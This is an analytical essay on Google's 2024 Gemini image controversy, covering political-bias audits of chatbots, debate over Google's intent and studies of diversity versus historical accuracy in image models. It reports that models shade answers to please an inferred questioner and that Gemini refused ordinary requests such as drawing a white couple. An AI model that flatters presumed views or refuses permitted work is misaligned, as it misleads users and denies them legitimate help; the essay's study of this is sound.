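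For the last row, the critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans the right-leaning one. The word limit had an effect presumably because 30 words leave little room for two sides. The difference made by the instruction "Do not give the essay a title" was within the margin of error. If the difference is real, the reason may be that the word "essay" invites a one-sided argument.

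Mentioning both sides is a weak test of neutrality, though. As a commenter pointed out, a model could always present both sides and then always recommend the left-wing policy. The critic's own stricter scoring supports this concern. Without added instructions or fringe questions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's left-leaning answers were moderate, and only 10.5% of all its answers were solidly left. The critic openly opposes Trump's campaign against "woke" AI and used newer OpenAI and Anthropic models to score the answers. However, the OpenAI model agreed with the newspaper's own labels in 178 of 180 cases.

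Academic tests have similar problems. Many use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that asks people to agree or disagree with short statements. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) compared 11 models using 30 variations of the prompt. It confirmed a considerable left lean in models trained to follow instructions, but found that the quiz exaggerated the lean for some of them. It also found that forcing a model to choose from fixed answers made its output unpredictable. Models may also refuse to answer, as Gemini and Claude repeatedly did when researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*

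The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the Political Compass Test and questions from the Pew Research Center's opinion surveys, and collected 30,990 responses. On the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70–77% of the time. When the researchers added "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", that share fell to 14–43%. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%.

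Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. Even with no information about the questioner, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. They conclude that a standard test partly measures flattery of an imagined examiner, whom the models usually described as a researcher, pollster or academic.

This counts against the view that developers gave their models a fixed ideology, because a single sentence would not remove one. But if a model's default assumption is that strangers want progressive answers, many of them will still get progressive answers. A reply that flatters conservatives is also little better for a conservative who wants an honest one.

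### How a model can lean without anyone's intent

Grok and Arya are the best evidence that staff politics cannot fully explain a left lean. Musk promotes Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, and Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles". Yet both gave more answers with only left-leaning arguments than with only right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok's developers trained it on the same data its competitors used, or even on those competitors' outputs.

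A language model learns by predicting text, so it picks up views that are common in its training text. Developers then train it to prefer credible sources such as scientific journals, health agencies and established newspapers. On subjects such as climate change and vaccines, repeating the expert consensus can sound left-wing in the United States, though not always elsewhere. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* cites a 2024 study in which researchers trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, to favour true statements and nothing else. The reward models still developed a modest left lean.

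Some conservatives now also blame the sources that chatbots draw on. Dan Schneider of MRC Free Speech America told Fox News that chatbots "disproportionately rely on left-wing media". He also accused the industry of pursuing a political agenda, but a chatbot could rely on such sources even if its developer had no such agenda.

If a company's politics determined its models' views, models from the same company should have similar views. But *How Chatbots became Political* describes tests by David Rozado, a researcher who measures chatbots' politics, in which one of three Meta models matched a group called Establishment Liberals and another matched the Ambivalent Right. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) found that ideological stance varies between models and depending on the language people use. Differences in training text explain this more easily than the views of staff in California do.

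But companies can change a model's politics when they want to. In The Washington Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights that matched Musk's own, which suggests that someone at xAI had intervened on that subject. Gemini's balance in 2026 was presumably deliberate too. Anthropic had been working on political even-handedness since early 2024, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*, and later published a test that uses paired prompts, formalizing the comparisons Gemini's critics had made by hand. Critics can fairly fault developers for leaving a known lean in place, even if the developers never chose it.

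A general left-wing lean in the training data doesn't explain why Gemini refused to draw white people, since ChatGPT also leaned left but drew them readily. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* suggests another mechanism, a "bigotry flinch reaction". Companies train hardest against racist output, and racist text online often appears alongside ordinary conservative opinions, so a model may learn to avoid both.

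The same could have happened with requests that specify white people. If the phrases in those requests are more common in racist writing than the equivalent phrases about other groups, a model could learn to avoid them without anyone at Google deciding that "white" was a suspicious word. Nobody has tested this on Gemini.

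## Did Google intend the result?

The conservative and safety readings disagree most sharply about intent. Wong's argument holds only if Google never wanted these pictures. But VentureBeat reported that, on the weekend after the pause, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen reposted Gemini's worst outputs and called them "deliberately programmed with the list of people and ideas its creators hate".

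It is also possible that some people at Google knew about the fault and the company launched the feature anyway. The table lists the evidence one would expect under each explanation.

| Explanation | Before launch | After the complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Google wanted these images | Staff saw pictures like the Black senators and approved of them | Google defends the pictures, or drops them only because of the outcry |
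| Google wanted variety and did not foresee the historical cases | Nobody tried requests such as "a pope" | Google withdraws the pictures but defends the aim |
| Parts of Google knew, and haste or poor coordination let the product ship | Some staff raised the fault, but nobody delayed the launch | Google withdraws the pictures, and staff reveal that they had warned about them |

Outsiders will struggle to tell whether Google overlooked the problem or ignored a warning about it, because it would have apologised in both cases. The two explanations differ almost entirely in what happened before 1 February 2024.

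### What Google's leaders said

"This wasn't what we intended," Raghavan wrote the day after the pause. He denied that Google had wanted inaccurate historical images but stood by the aim of showing a range of people.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave much the same account in Barcelona on 26 February. According to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024), he said Google had wanted Gemini to show a "universal range of possibilities" but had applied a "well-intended feature" too "bluntly". Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google's Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024) quotes him calling the trouble "one of the nuances that comes with advanced AI". This is generous to Google, since anyone could predict that a rule that varies everyone's ethnicity would produce inaccurate images of Vikings.

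NBC Boston reported that Hassabis, Google's top AI executive, also expected the feature back within a few weeks. It took six months. He may have just been optimistic, but the mistake suggests that he did not yet understand how much was wrong.

In early March, Brin said Google had not tested the feature thoroughly, which also suggests the result was an oversight. He added that any company's text model, including ChatGPT and Grok, will say things that "feel far left" if people test it deeply enough, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Later tests of chatbots partly support this. But he was talking about text models, and Google had deliberately tuned its image feature to show a range of people.

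These denials deserve some weight because the three men told a consistent story, and a false one would have been risky when so many employees knew how the feature worked. But they all spoke for the same company within about ten days of the pause, so their accounts are hardly independent. Poor testing is also one of the least damaging faults Google could have admitted. None of the three explained who had tested or approved the feature.

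Mowshowitz found Raghavan's post disingenuous for a similar reason, because it didn't explain how Google could have been unaware of how wrong things had gone. He also doubted the stated motive of serving users worldwide, since Gemini had access to each user's location but didn't use it. That is a fair criticism of the design, but it doesn't prove that Google was hiding another motive, because a single rule for everyone is also easier to build.

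### The reported warning

Solana reported the main evidence against a simple oversight. People close to the project told him that someone had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before launch. They also said the team understood that its diversity system made results much worse, even for harmless requests. Employees from other teams had tried to help, but the Gemini team lost or ignored their offers.

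If this is true, Google's leaders left out something important. But the warning may not have been about historical images. A tester who asked for pictures of car mechanics and got too few white ones could have complained of overdiversification without thinking of popes or German soldiers. Solana does not report who gave the warning, whether it mentioned history, or whether it reached anyone with the power to delay the launch.

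Solana's sources are also hard to assess. They were anonymous, they spoke to an outlet that was attacking Google's management, and some may have wanted to shift blame to another team. Solana obtained screenshots of the company's advice on language, but he cites no document for the warning.

On the other hand, a warning could easily have had no effect in a company as disorganised as the one Solana describes. Nobody he interviewed could name a person responsible for the failure, and the image-generation safety team did not build on the policies Google's search team had developed over many years.

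Another of Solana's claims fits Andreessen's view better. Several people told him that the Gemini team agreed after the scandal that its real mistake was drawing Black and Asian Nazis, which was offensive to people of colour. The team was apparently less troubled by the absence of white people from other pictures. If so, some of its members were content with much of what Gemini drew. But Solana blames this attitude on press coverage the team read during the scandal, so it is weak evidence of what the team wanted beforehand.

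### Was the result too obvious to miss?

In the post about Gemini following its instructions, which Stratechery quoted, Silver also asked "how it got greenlit" by a $1.8 trillion company when its behaviour was so predictable. Mowshowitz considered this a strong argument that Google intended the result, since an instruction to diversify every picture has an obvious effect on historical scenes.

A writer who had worked at Google made a related argument in The American Mind's *Are we ready to live in our new digital environment?*. The writer reasoned that "surely someone noticed" the problem before release, since the company has over 100,000 employees, and asked why Google's culture rewarded silence.

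Most Google employees had nothing to do with Gemini, so their number matters less than it seems. The public also had the feature for almost three weeks before complaints built up. Some early users probably noticed the odd pictures but had too few followers to draw attention to them. Still, the delay suggests that the fault was less obvious than it looks in hindsight. Testers have less of an excuse for missing it, because their job is to look for faults.

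The argument also assumes that the people in charge could see an unconditional instruction. If Google's full policy made an exception for history that the smaller rewriting model never learned, someone could have read the policy carefully and found nothing wrong, and only a test would have exposed the problem.

Two other facts count against the idea that Google wanted the historical pictures. Meta's image generator made similar errors, and the two companies are more likely to have taken the same careless shortcut than to have both wanted false history. Gemini also refused the correctly spelt request for a German soldier in 1943, so Google had apparently tried to block the picture that later embarrassed it most.

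The pictures were predictable, which is good evidence that Google was negligent. To show that Google wanted them, critics would also need evidence that the people in charge had seen such pictures and liked them.

### What the quick withdrawal proves

Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people within about two days of the first widely read complaints. That speed is hard to reconcile with a firm commitment to images such as Black senators from 1850, but it doesn't rule out a weaker kind of intent. Mowshowitz raised the possibility that Google had intended the results, or at least been fine with them, until the outcry made it reconsider. In that case, Google would also have withdrawn the feature quickly.

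The policy Google kept is more informative about its intent. Krawczyk conceded the historical errors but promised to keep showing a range of people for open-ended requests. If Google had been willing to say anything to calm its critics, it would probably have dropped that policy too, since many of them disliked it. Google seems to have wanted variety in images for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, but had no particular wish to produce historically inaccurate ones, such as female popes.

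Another possible explanation is that Google set the rule too strong on purpose and planned to relax it later. Google could expect complaints whatever Gemini drew, and it may have thought that pictures with too much diversity would do it less harm than pictures that looked racist. This would explain why Gemini erred toward too much diversity rather than too little. But a company that weighed its risks so carefully would presumably have made an exception for popes and Founding Fathers, since that would hardly have exposed it to charges of racism.

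### The pressure to catch up with OpenAI

The journalist Matthew Yglesias stressed how much pressure Google was under to release AI products before they were ready. Mowshowitz agreed, and thought the company had released the first Gemini models as soon as they could compete with ChatGPT.

The most detailed account of this pressure comes from a former senior employee who spoke anonymously in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. The source said reviewers judged Bard unsafe to release, but the director of their team edited their responses and passed the product to senior leaders anyway. She defended this by saying that Bard was a preview, and that Google did not normally require the same review for previews. According to the source, when some employees asked to examine the model's data because early results worried them, they heard that Google was "losing to ChatGPT" and had to get to market.

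The source also described how a warning could get lost. Staff submitted products for review through an online form called CHAOS, which had no alerts and usually no deadlines. Some reviewers had no technical background. Teams that built AI products could refuse to run tests that the fairness specialists requested, because the two groups reported to different executives. Promotions depended on launches. Mitchell, whose politics differ greatly from those of most Fox viewers, described the same incentive to the Senate.

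Google replied that these were "old claims" from a single former employee and that they inaccurately described how it launches AI products. The account does seem to be mainly about Bard's original launch in 2023, before the image feature existed. It shows how Google may have handled warnings, but not that it handled this one the same way.

It also offers evidence against the view that Google put diversity above everything else. The former employee said that after ChatGPT appeared, Google's attitude was "We don't care about fairness anymore". But one of Solana's sources estimated that the team spent about half its engineering hours on diversity. Both could be right if Google treated racist pictures mainly as a threat to its reputation. The former employee said that reviews had shifted from a product's effects on users to its risks for the business. A company with that priority might work hard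 to avoid a scandal over racist pictures and pay little attention to whether the pictures were accurate.

Haste can explain a missing test, but not why Gemini's errors leaned so consistently one way. In HotAir's *Google's Problems Are Worse Than I Thought* (2024), a columnist describes having planned to blame a rushed release and to add that too many Black Founding Fathers was not much of a problem. Then users turned to Gemini's text answers, and the columnist concluded that Google had programmed it to avoid offending the most left-wing 5% of Americans.

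The writer was right that haste alone does not explain the images, but could have kept it as part of the explanation. Google's staff could have strongly feared offending progressives and also had too little time to check how that fear had affected the product. A rushed team is more likely to rely on what its members already assume.

Poor coordination may matter as much as speed. Kantrowitz (2024), in *Inside the Crisis at Google*, argued that accounts based on the culture war give Google's "organizational coherence a bit too much credit". The newsletter Good Tech Things found a comic example in Google's product names, which included Gemini Business, Gemini Enterprise, Gemini Advanced and Gemini for Google Workspace, none of which had existed a year earlier. Confusing names make a carefully coordinated plan harder to imagine, though they don't show that anyone ignored a warning.

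### Intending a policy and intending its consequences

Much of the dispute comes from treating "did Google mean it?" as one question, when someone can act deliberately without intending, or even foreseeing, the result. A dentist drills a tooth to treat it, knowing that this may hurt but not wanting the patient to suffer. A careless dentist may drill just as deliberately without realising that the drill is touching a nerve.

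Google intended Gemini to show a range of people. Its executives defended that policy, and Platformer considered it legitimate to rewrite requests for this purpose. It is less clear whether anyone foresaw the historical errors, though Solana's report suggests that some people foresaw at least part of the problem. There is no good evidence that anyone wanted errors such as the image of a Black senator in 1850.

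The answer may also depend on the type of request. When users complained about the pictures of women of various nationalities, Krawczyk at first responded, in Mowshowitz's view, as if everything were fine, so Google may well have been satisfied with those results. But a policy of variety does not require a chatbot to refuse requests for pictures of a white couple, and someone who intended the variety could have been surprised by the refusals.

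This mixed answer is compatible with all three readings, but it weakens the strongest version of each. Andreessen's claim of deliberate programming goes too far, but conservatives can still object to the policy and to a workplace where, as former employees told Block and Reingold, people censored themselves. If someone warned the developers, Mitchell's suspicion that they missed the danger would be partly wrong, but the warning's failure would support her other argument, that the people who foresee such problems have too little power. Wong could no longer say that the results surprised everyone at Google, but the company would still have released a system whose behaviour its leaders disowned.

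Mowshowitz counted even deliberate misdirection as a failure of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He suggested that what the Gemini team wanted may have differed from what was good for Google's shareholders and users. If the team got exactly the pictures it wanted, a small group used a powerful system to serve its own aims, and its technical skill made matters worse.

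This is a reasonable point about the dangers of AI, but it uses the word too broadly, because better training methods can't determine whose wishes a model should follow.

### Records that would settle it

None of the insiders' accounts comes from a named member of the team that built the feature. Google's internal records would be much better evidence.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
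| Dated versions of the full diversity instructions | Whether Google made an exception for historical subjects |
| Test requests from before 1 February 2024, with the pictures | Whether anyone at Google saw a female pope or a Black senator |
| Messages and bug reports about "overdiversification" | Who gave the warning, what it covered and who received it |
| The launch review and its approvals | Whether the people who approved the feature knew of the warning |
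| The log of changes to Gemini's refusals | When it began to refuse white couples, and what caused this |

The log matters because Raghavan wrote that Gemini had grown too cautious "over time". If this change happened after launch, even thorough testing in January would have missed the refusals.

A reply to the warning would be the most revealing record. If a manager wrote that the team would fix the problem after launch, haste was probably to blame. If the manager had seen the pictures of popes and senators and wrote that they looked as they should, Andreessen was closer to the truth than Google has admitted.

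## Can an image model be both varied and historically accurate?

Google wanted varied pictures of people, and its critics wanted accurate ones. The episode looks like poor work if a developer can achieve both. It looks more like a choice of values, or a limit on how well developers can steer image models, if more variety always means less accuracy. Research since 2024 suggests that the two aims rarely conflict if a system handles each request individually. They conflict when a developer applies one rule to every request, as Google apparently did.

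### Requests that history settles and requests it leaves open

Demographic factuality is how closely the race and sex of the people in a picture match the historical record for the event or group the user named. Some requests leave no room for variety. In *FACT-OR-FAIR*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) proved that more variety means less accuracy when a question has one right answer.

Suppose a model picks one of k groups each time it answers, and picks the right one in a share a of its answers. Huang and colleagues measure variety on a scale from 0, when the model always picks the same group, to 1, when it picks every group equally often. The highest variety the model can reach is

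−[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a) / (k − 1))] / log k

With four groups, the highest diversity score a model can reach is 0.90 if it is right half the time, 0.31 if it is right 90% of the time, and 0 if it is always right.

The proof covers repeated answers to the same question, so a model could still draw only white men as senators in 1850 and a wide range of people as doctors today. To do both, the system has to tell the two kinds of request apart, and many historical requests fall somewhere between them.

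| Request | What history settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A US senator in 1850 | A white man | Age and appearance |
| A German soldier in 1943 | A man, almost always white | Rare exceptions, such as the Indian volunteers |
| A Roman legionary | A man, usually from the empire's own territory | Which part of the empire he came from |
| A farmer in the 18th century | Tools and clothes of the period | Sex and, since the user named no country, almost any ethnicity |
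| A doctor today | Very little | Sex and ethnicity |

Rome recruited soldiers in Europe, North Africa and the Near East, so a picture of a North African legionary can be accurate. A hundred pictures that all show pale northern Europeans would be less accurate than a mixed set. An East Asian legionary would still be very improbable. An accurate set of legionaries would therefore show a range of people, but a narrower one than Gemini's reported instruction would have produced.

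*Agonistic Image Generation*, a 2025 user study, found that some participants preferred more diverse pictures because they seemed truer to the subject. One of them, looking at a diverse crowd worshipping Jesus, said "I think that's just how it is." Many participants still worried that diversity made pictures less factual, but the study concludes that a strict choice between diversity and accuracy is too narrow a way to think about such pictures.

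### What a blanket instruction does to accuracy

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which appeared a few months after the pause, is the most direct test of Google's kind of rule. It introduced DoFaiR, a benchmark that measures how much a diversity instruction reduces accuracy. The study couldn't include Gemini because Google had switched off its pictures of people, so it tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well today's models perform.

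Wan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o list famous events since 1700 in six parts of the world, along with groups of people who took part in each. GPT-4o then wrote search queries about each group. It used the Wikipedia passages they returned to record which race or gender was dominant in the group and which others were present. The researchers dropped entries without supporting text and balanced the rest by region. This left 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender.

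Two student volunteers checked 130 of the entries against the sources and judged about 93% of the labels correct. That is accurate enough to reveal a large effect, but the labels also reflect any gaps in Wikipedia.

For each entry, the researchers asked the image models for the faces of representative people in the group, then repeated the request with each of two diversity phrases. One, adapted from Bianchi and colleagues, asked for people "from diverse racial groups". The other was an instruction to imagine that anyone could belong to the group, whatever their skin colour. Both phrases also had versions for gender. The program FairFace sorted the faces into seven racial groups and two genders, and the researchers calculated four scores.

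| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Dominant accuracy | The share of all possible groups that the picture correctly shows as dominant or not dominant |
| Involved accuracy | The share of all possible groups that the picture correctly shows as present or absent |
| Involved F1 | A combined score for present and absent groups, which falls when the picture adds a group wrongly or leaves one out |
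| Diversity divergence | The number of groups in the picture minus the number in the record, divided by the number of possible groups; zero is ideal |

The accuracy scores are more lenient than they look. If the record has white people as the dominant group and the picture shows East Asians, the picture is wrong about two racial groups and right about the other five. It therefore scores 71% for dominant accuracy despite showing the wrong dominant group.

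Both phrases made DALL-E 3 less accurate. Its involved accuracy on race fell from 64.9% to about 56.5%, and its dominant accuracy from 77.4% to about 72%. A typical picture had 1.3 racial groups too many without a diversity phrase and about two too many with one. (OpenAI designed DALL-E 3 to work with requests that ChatGPT had rewritten, so even the plain requests may have involved some intervention.) Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% with one phrase and 58.6% with the other.

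Wan and colleagues also followed individual cases. In the race portion, adding a phrase to the prompt made 54.7% of DALL-E 3's cases more diverse, and 63.8% of those also became less factual. So about 35% of all race cases became both more diverse and less factual, an effect they call the "factuality tax." For gender, the figure was 26%.

The other 36% of cases that became more diverse did not become less factual. One likely reason is that many groups in history were mixed. The average entry on race lists more than two racial groups as present, so adding another group is sometimes correct. Applying one instruction everywhere does reduce accuracy, but not in every picture it makes more varied.

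One of the paper's main figures is less reliable. Wan and colleagues report that the phrases raised diversity divergence by 182% on average, but most of that increase comes from DALL-E 3's results on gender, where divergence started at only 5%. One of the two gender results is also identical to a Stable Diffusion result on all four scores, probably because of a copying error.

### Looking up the facts first

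Wan and colleagues then tried to keep the diversity phrase without losing accuracy. Their remedy, fact-augmented intervention, looks up who took part in an event before it writes the final request:

1. A language model writes search queries about the group in the request, including whether any members of each racial group took part.
2. The system searches Wikipedia and keeps the most relevant passages.
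3. A language model reads the passages, works out the group's likely racial make-up and turns this into an instruction for the image model.
4. The system adds the instruction to the request, which still contains the diversity phrase, and DALL-E 3 draws the picture.

The researchers compared this with two simpler methods. In one, the language model reasoned step by step about the request. In the other, it wrote down facts about the group from its training, without searching. The table shows DALL-E 3's involved accuracy on race.

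| What DALL-E 3 received | With "from diverse racial groups" | With the "anyone could belong" phrase |
|---|---|---|
| The diversity phrase alone | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Plus step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| Plus the language model's own knowledge | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| Plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% |

Looking up facts raised accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points, a relative gain of over 22%. This brought accuracy above the 64.9% that DALL-E 3 scored without any diversity phrase. Step-by-step reasoning was less reliable because the diversity phrase could still mislead the model. The model might correctly infer that only men had taken part in an event and then plan how to add women.

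The comparison favors the remedy, because the remedy searches Wikipedia the same way the researchers did to produce the answer key. Even with that advantage, it got about three in ten of the group labels wrong. It also did not work with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which produced distorted pictures when the researchers gave it longer requests.

Still, a small university team using commercial models reduced the problem within months of Google's pause. That supports the view that Google's rule was poorly made more than it supports the idea that a slightly better rule would have removed all the errors.

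### When treating groups differently is correct

A system that looks up facts must first recognise that race or sex matters to the request. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) studies whether language models can do this. It begins with Gemini's images of Nazi soldiers and argues that researchers have too often treated any distinction between groups as unfair. In one of its examples, Gemini's text model suggested the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China.

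The researchers wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Half call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them the same. One question describes a clothing shop that bans staff from wearing anything on their heads, and asks which headpiece it might refuse to allow at an interview. The right answer is a baseball cap, because US law generally requires employers to accommodate a hijab. Some questions have factual answers, while others depend on values that the researchers state.

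Wang and colleagues used two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for different treatment on which the model picks the right group. A model could do well on this by always singling out a group, so the second score, contextual awareness, penalises singling one out when both should be treated alike. It is the number of correct picks divided by the total of correct picks and these errors. Random guessing scores one third on both.

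Two of the ten models tested, GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b, scored nearly perfectly on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Of the 37 older benchmarks that the researchers reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups. A company's model could therefore pass the standard tests even if it couldn't distinguish real differences between groups from false ones.

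Instructions to be unbiased usually made the results worse. A model that had correctly said that women were over-represented in an occupation could then say that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences raised the first score but lowered the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single prompt is likely to make a model recognize when different treatment is appropriate. Gemini's reported instruction was a single prompt of this kind, although these experiments involved only text.

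Newer work suggests that models can often judge whether group differences matter in a situation, but don't do so before answering. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, make that judgement first and then answer the question. This gave the best difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. A request rewriter could likewise decide whether group differences matter before rewriting a request.

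The extra step isn't a complete solution. When Zhang and colleagues gave models the correct answer to the first question, the models' final answers didn't always improve and sometimes got worse. The researchers also left out the factual questions, so they didn't test whether a model can correctly identify who served in the Roman army.

### Historical images since 2025

By mid-2025, image models were more likely to show too little variety than too much. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with 60 short descriptions. Twenty, such as "farmer", left race and gender open. The other 40, such as "pope" and "viking", had an assigned gender or race.

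The models were scored on precision and recall. Precision is the share of groups shown in the pictures that belong there, and it falls when a model adds false variety. Recall is the share of groups that belong in the pictures that appear in them, and it falls when a model keeps drawing the same type of person. A model that drew both male and female popes would have full recall on gender but only 50% precision. One that drew every farmer as a man would have full precision but only 50% recall.

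Nearly all the models had high precision, but most had poor recall, including Imagen 3, which Google used to bring back pictures of people. Adobe's Firefly had the best recall but added false variety more often than the others. So a developer could still err in either direction, and most erred towards stereotypes.

Friedrich and colleagues also found a fairly simple way to improve both precision and recall. They had a language model repeatedly complete a sentence about what gender and descent the face of, say, a pope would have, then added the majority answer to the image request. With this method, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored higher on both measures than either the unaltered model or Firefly. Adding traits at random also increased variety, but with more historical errors.

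This is the best evidence that a model can be both varied and accurate, but the test is small and its answer key is debatable. The key assigns a race to "roman legionary", so a model that accurately drew the Roman army's racial diversity might lose marks.

Errors are more mixed when requests are vaguer. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) made 30,000 pictures with three openly available models. Each request put an unnamed person in a period, such as someone listening to music in the 18th century. The models generally drew too many white people, and FLUX.1 drew too many men, even in cooking scenes. But non-white people were heavily over-represented in some activities, including farming and religion. The researchers suspect that these patterns came from associations in the training data rather than from anything about the period.

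No historical record covers requests this broad, so De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić compared the pictures with GPT-4o's estimates of who would plausibly have been present. They partly checked these estimates against historical statistics on education, farming and work. Their method can identify large distortions, but it can't show that a particular picture is wrong.

The models also made mistakes unrelated to race or sex. They showed people with headphones in the 18th century and with a laptop in the 1930s. An automatic check flagged such objects in a quarter of one model's pictures of the 1930s, although the check agreed with human judges only 75% of the time. Gemini's critics concentrated on ethnicity, but a model can get ethnicity right and still depict the period inaccurately.

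Systems that search for information before drawing still often get period details wrong. *ToolArtist* (2026) describes a request for a scene in the Chilean port of Antofagasta in 1891, with a checklist of ten details. The best of three systems got five right, including the workers' clothes and the desert landscape, and the others got three and two. This is a single example, and the checklist didn't cover ethnicity.

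### Google's newer models

Recent tests of Google's image models found the opposite fault from Gemini's in 2024. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave Imagen 4 Fast 150 prompts for people with particular jobs, home towns and surnames, and ran each prompt 100 times. Compared with US census data, the images showed too many white people and too few Black people. An automatic classifier labelled someone as Black in only 172 of the roughly 15,000 images.

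Imagen 4 Fast underrepresented Black people, compared with the census, in every request where they made up more than 5% of the real population. When the researchers asked for "a person from Baltimore", it drew far too many white people. The request didn't specify a race, but the city was useful information about whom to draw, much as the year is in a request for a German soldier in 1943.

Overall, about 31% of the model's pictures would have had to show someone from a different group to match the census. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo did worse, at 45%, partly because Asian people made up a much larger share of its pictures than of the US population. A national census is a questionable target for a worldwide product, but most models don't match the world's population either. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared eight Western and Chinese models with global population figures,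 and all of them were far off on race.

Balestri's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image supports the same conclusion, since almost all the faces the model generated were white. When the prompt didn't specify what a person should look like, the model also generated young people, with an average apparent age of 26.5.

Neither study of Google's models included prompts for historical scenes. Mucher and colleagues also chose a fast, cheap version of Imagen, and both teams may have bypassed steps that the Gemini app adds. The results therefore don't show whether Gemini still depicts senators of 1850 as Black, but they do show that stereotyped defaults, Google's original reason for intervening, remained in its image models two years later.

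Better accuracy wouldn't settle what a model should draw when a request doesn't specify race. Mucher and colleagues note that only 5% of American lawyers are Black, and ask whether pictures should reflect that or show a more equal future. They leave the decision to the schools and companies that use the models. Mitchell's proposal to work out what the user intends would help when the request contains clues, but "a lawyer" contains almost none. For requests like this, the developer does have to choose between values.

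### The 99% forecast

These results bear on Mowshowitz's forecast, in a February 2024 post, that 99% reliability would be easy and 99.99% very hard. He also doubted that an easy and complete solution would appear within a year, meaning one that avoided silly refusals, people who didn't belong in the scene and a worrying lack of variety.

His doubt was justified. Seventeen months later, Friedrich and colleagues found that most models still drew too narrow a range of people, while Firefly was more varied but less accurate.

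The 99% figure is harder to assess. In the DoFaiR tests, involved accuracy on race never rose above 69.5%, but that score falls when a picture leaves out even a small minority that was present at an event, while Mowshowitz had in mind a product that usually avoids obvious mistakes. The sentence-completion method of Friedrich and colleagues resembles his proposal, since both ask a language model who would normally appear. It worked without retraining the image model, which fits his view that a large improvement would be easy but doesn't show that the method reaches 99%.

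Most of these studies also use tools that are too inaccurate to check such a figure. When Huang and colleagues compared the program FairFace with human judgements on 100 generated pictures, FairFace got the race wrong about 20% of the time. DeepFace, another common program, was wrong 38% of the time. Even a perfect image model would appear to make many mistakes if either program were used to classify its pictures.

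People would have to check the pictures instead. To be 95% confident that a model makes mistakes in less than 1% of its pictures, they would need to see about 300 randomly chosen pictures without a mistake. For 99.99% reliability, they would need about 30,000. They could check a picture of a pope in a second, but for a Roman legionary they would first have to agree on which faces count as mistakes.

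## How the readings competed in the press and in US policy

Few of the people who argued publicly about Gemini had measurements like these. They argued mostly about whom the pictures had wronged, and politicians later adopted the explanation that fit their view of who had been wronged.

### Who was wronged?

The New York Times opened its report with Gemini's images of German soldiers and linked them in the first sentence to fears that AI would spread misinformation. It mentioned Gemini's refusals to draw white couples several paragraphs later. AllSides, a site that sorts news by the outlet's political leaning, reproduces the Times headline in *Google Chatbot’s A.I. Images Put People of Color in Nazi-Era Uniforms* (2024) and labels it "From the Left". Robertson's headline in The Verge also referred to "racially diverse Nazis".

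Critics on the right thought this missed the main offence. Blaze Media's *Google AI chatbot mocked and ridiculed for generating bizarre woke images* accused the chatbot of "excising white people from history". The New York Post's cover story carried the words "History messin'", and House Republicans reposted it with the caption "Joe Biden's America", according to Platformer.

Some outlets outside the conservative press agreed. Fortune, a business magazine, wrote of a "racial rewriting of history" and reported that Pichai's memo had in effect admitted favouritism toward ethnic minorities. In the memo's widely quoted sentence, Pichai had written only that some responses had "shown bias", and Fortune itself added whom the bias favoured.

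ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, complained instead that pictures of Black and Native American women as senators in the 1800s hide the discrimination that kept them out of the Senate. On this view, the pictures wronged the people the Senate had excluded.

These complaints can all be true of the same product, but they call for different fixes. If Google had blocked every picture of German soldiers, it would have addressed the complaint in the Times' headline but not helped the white couple who couldn't get a picture. Solana blamed press coverage for the Gemini team's reported view that its real mistake was the Nazi images. If he was right, the headlines may have influenced what Google set out to fix.

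Explanations based on competence got less attention. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do it in time. GZERO Media attributed much of the criticism to "bad-faith internet critics" but thought the scandal pointed to a real problem.

The safety reading got even less attention. Reason wrote that the affair "wasn't really about AI at all", but about the "woke humans" who make it, and contrasted it with the usual worry about "robot overlords". The safety reading may have received less attention partly because it has no obvious victim, and a company's weak control over its software is harder for a newspaper to illustrate than a Black man in a German uniform.

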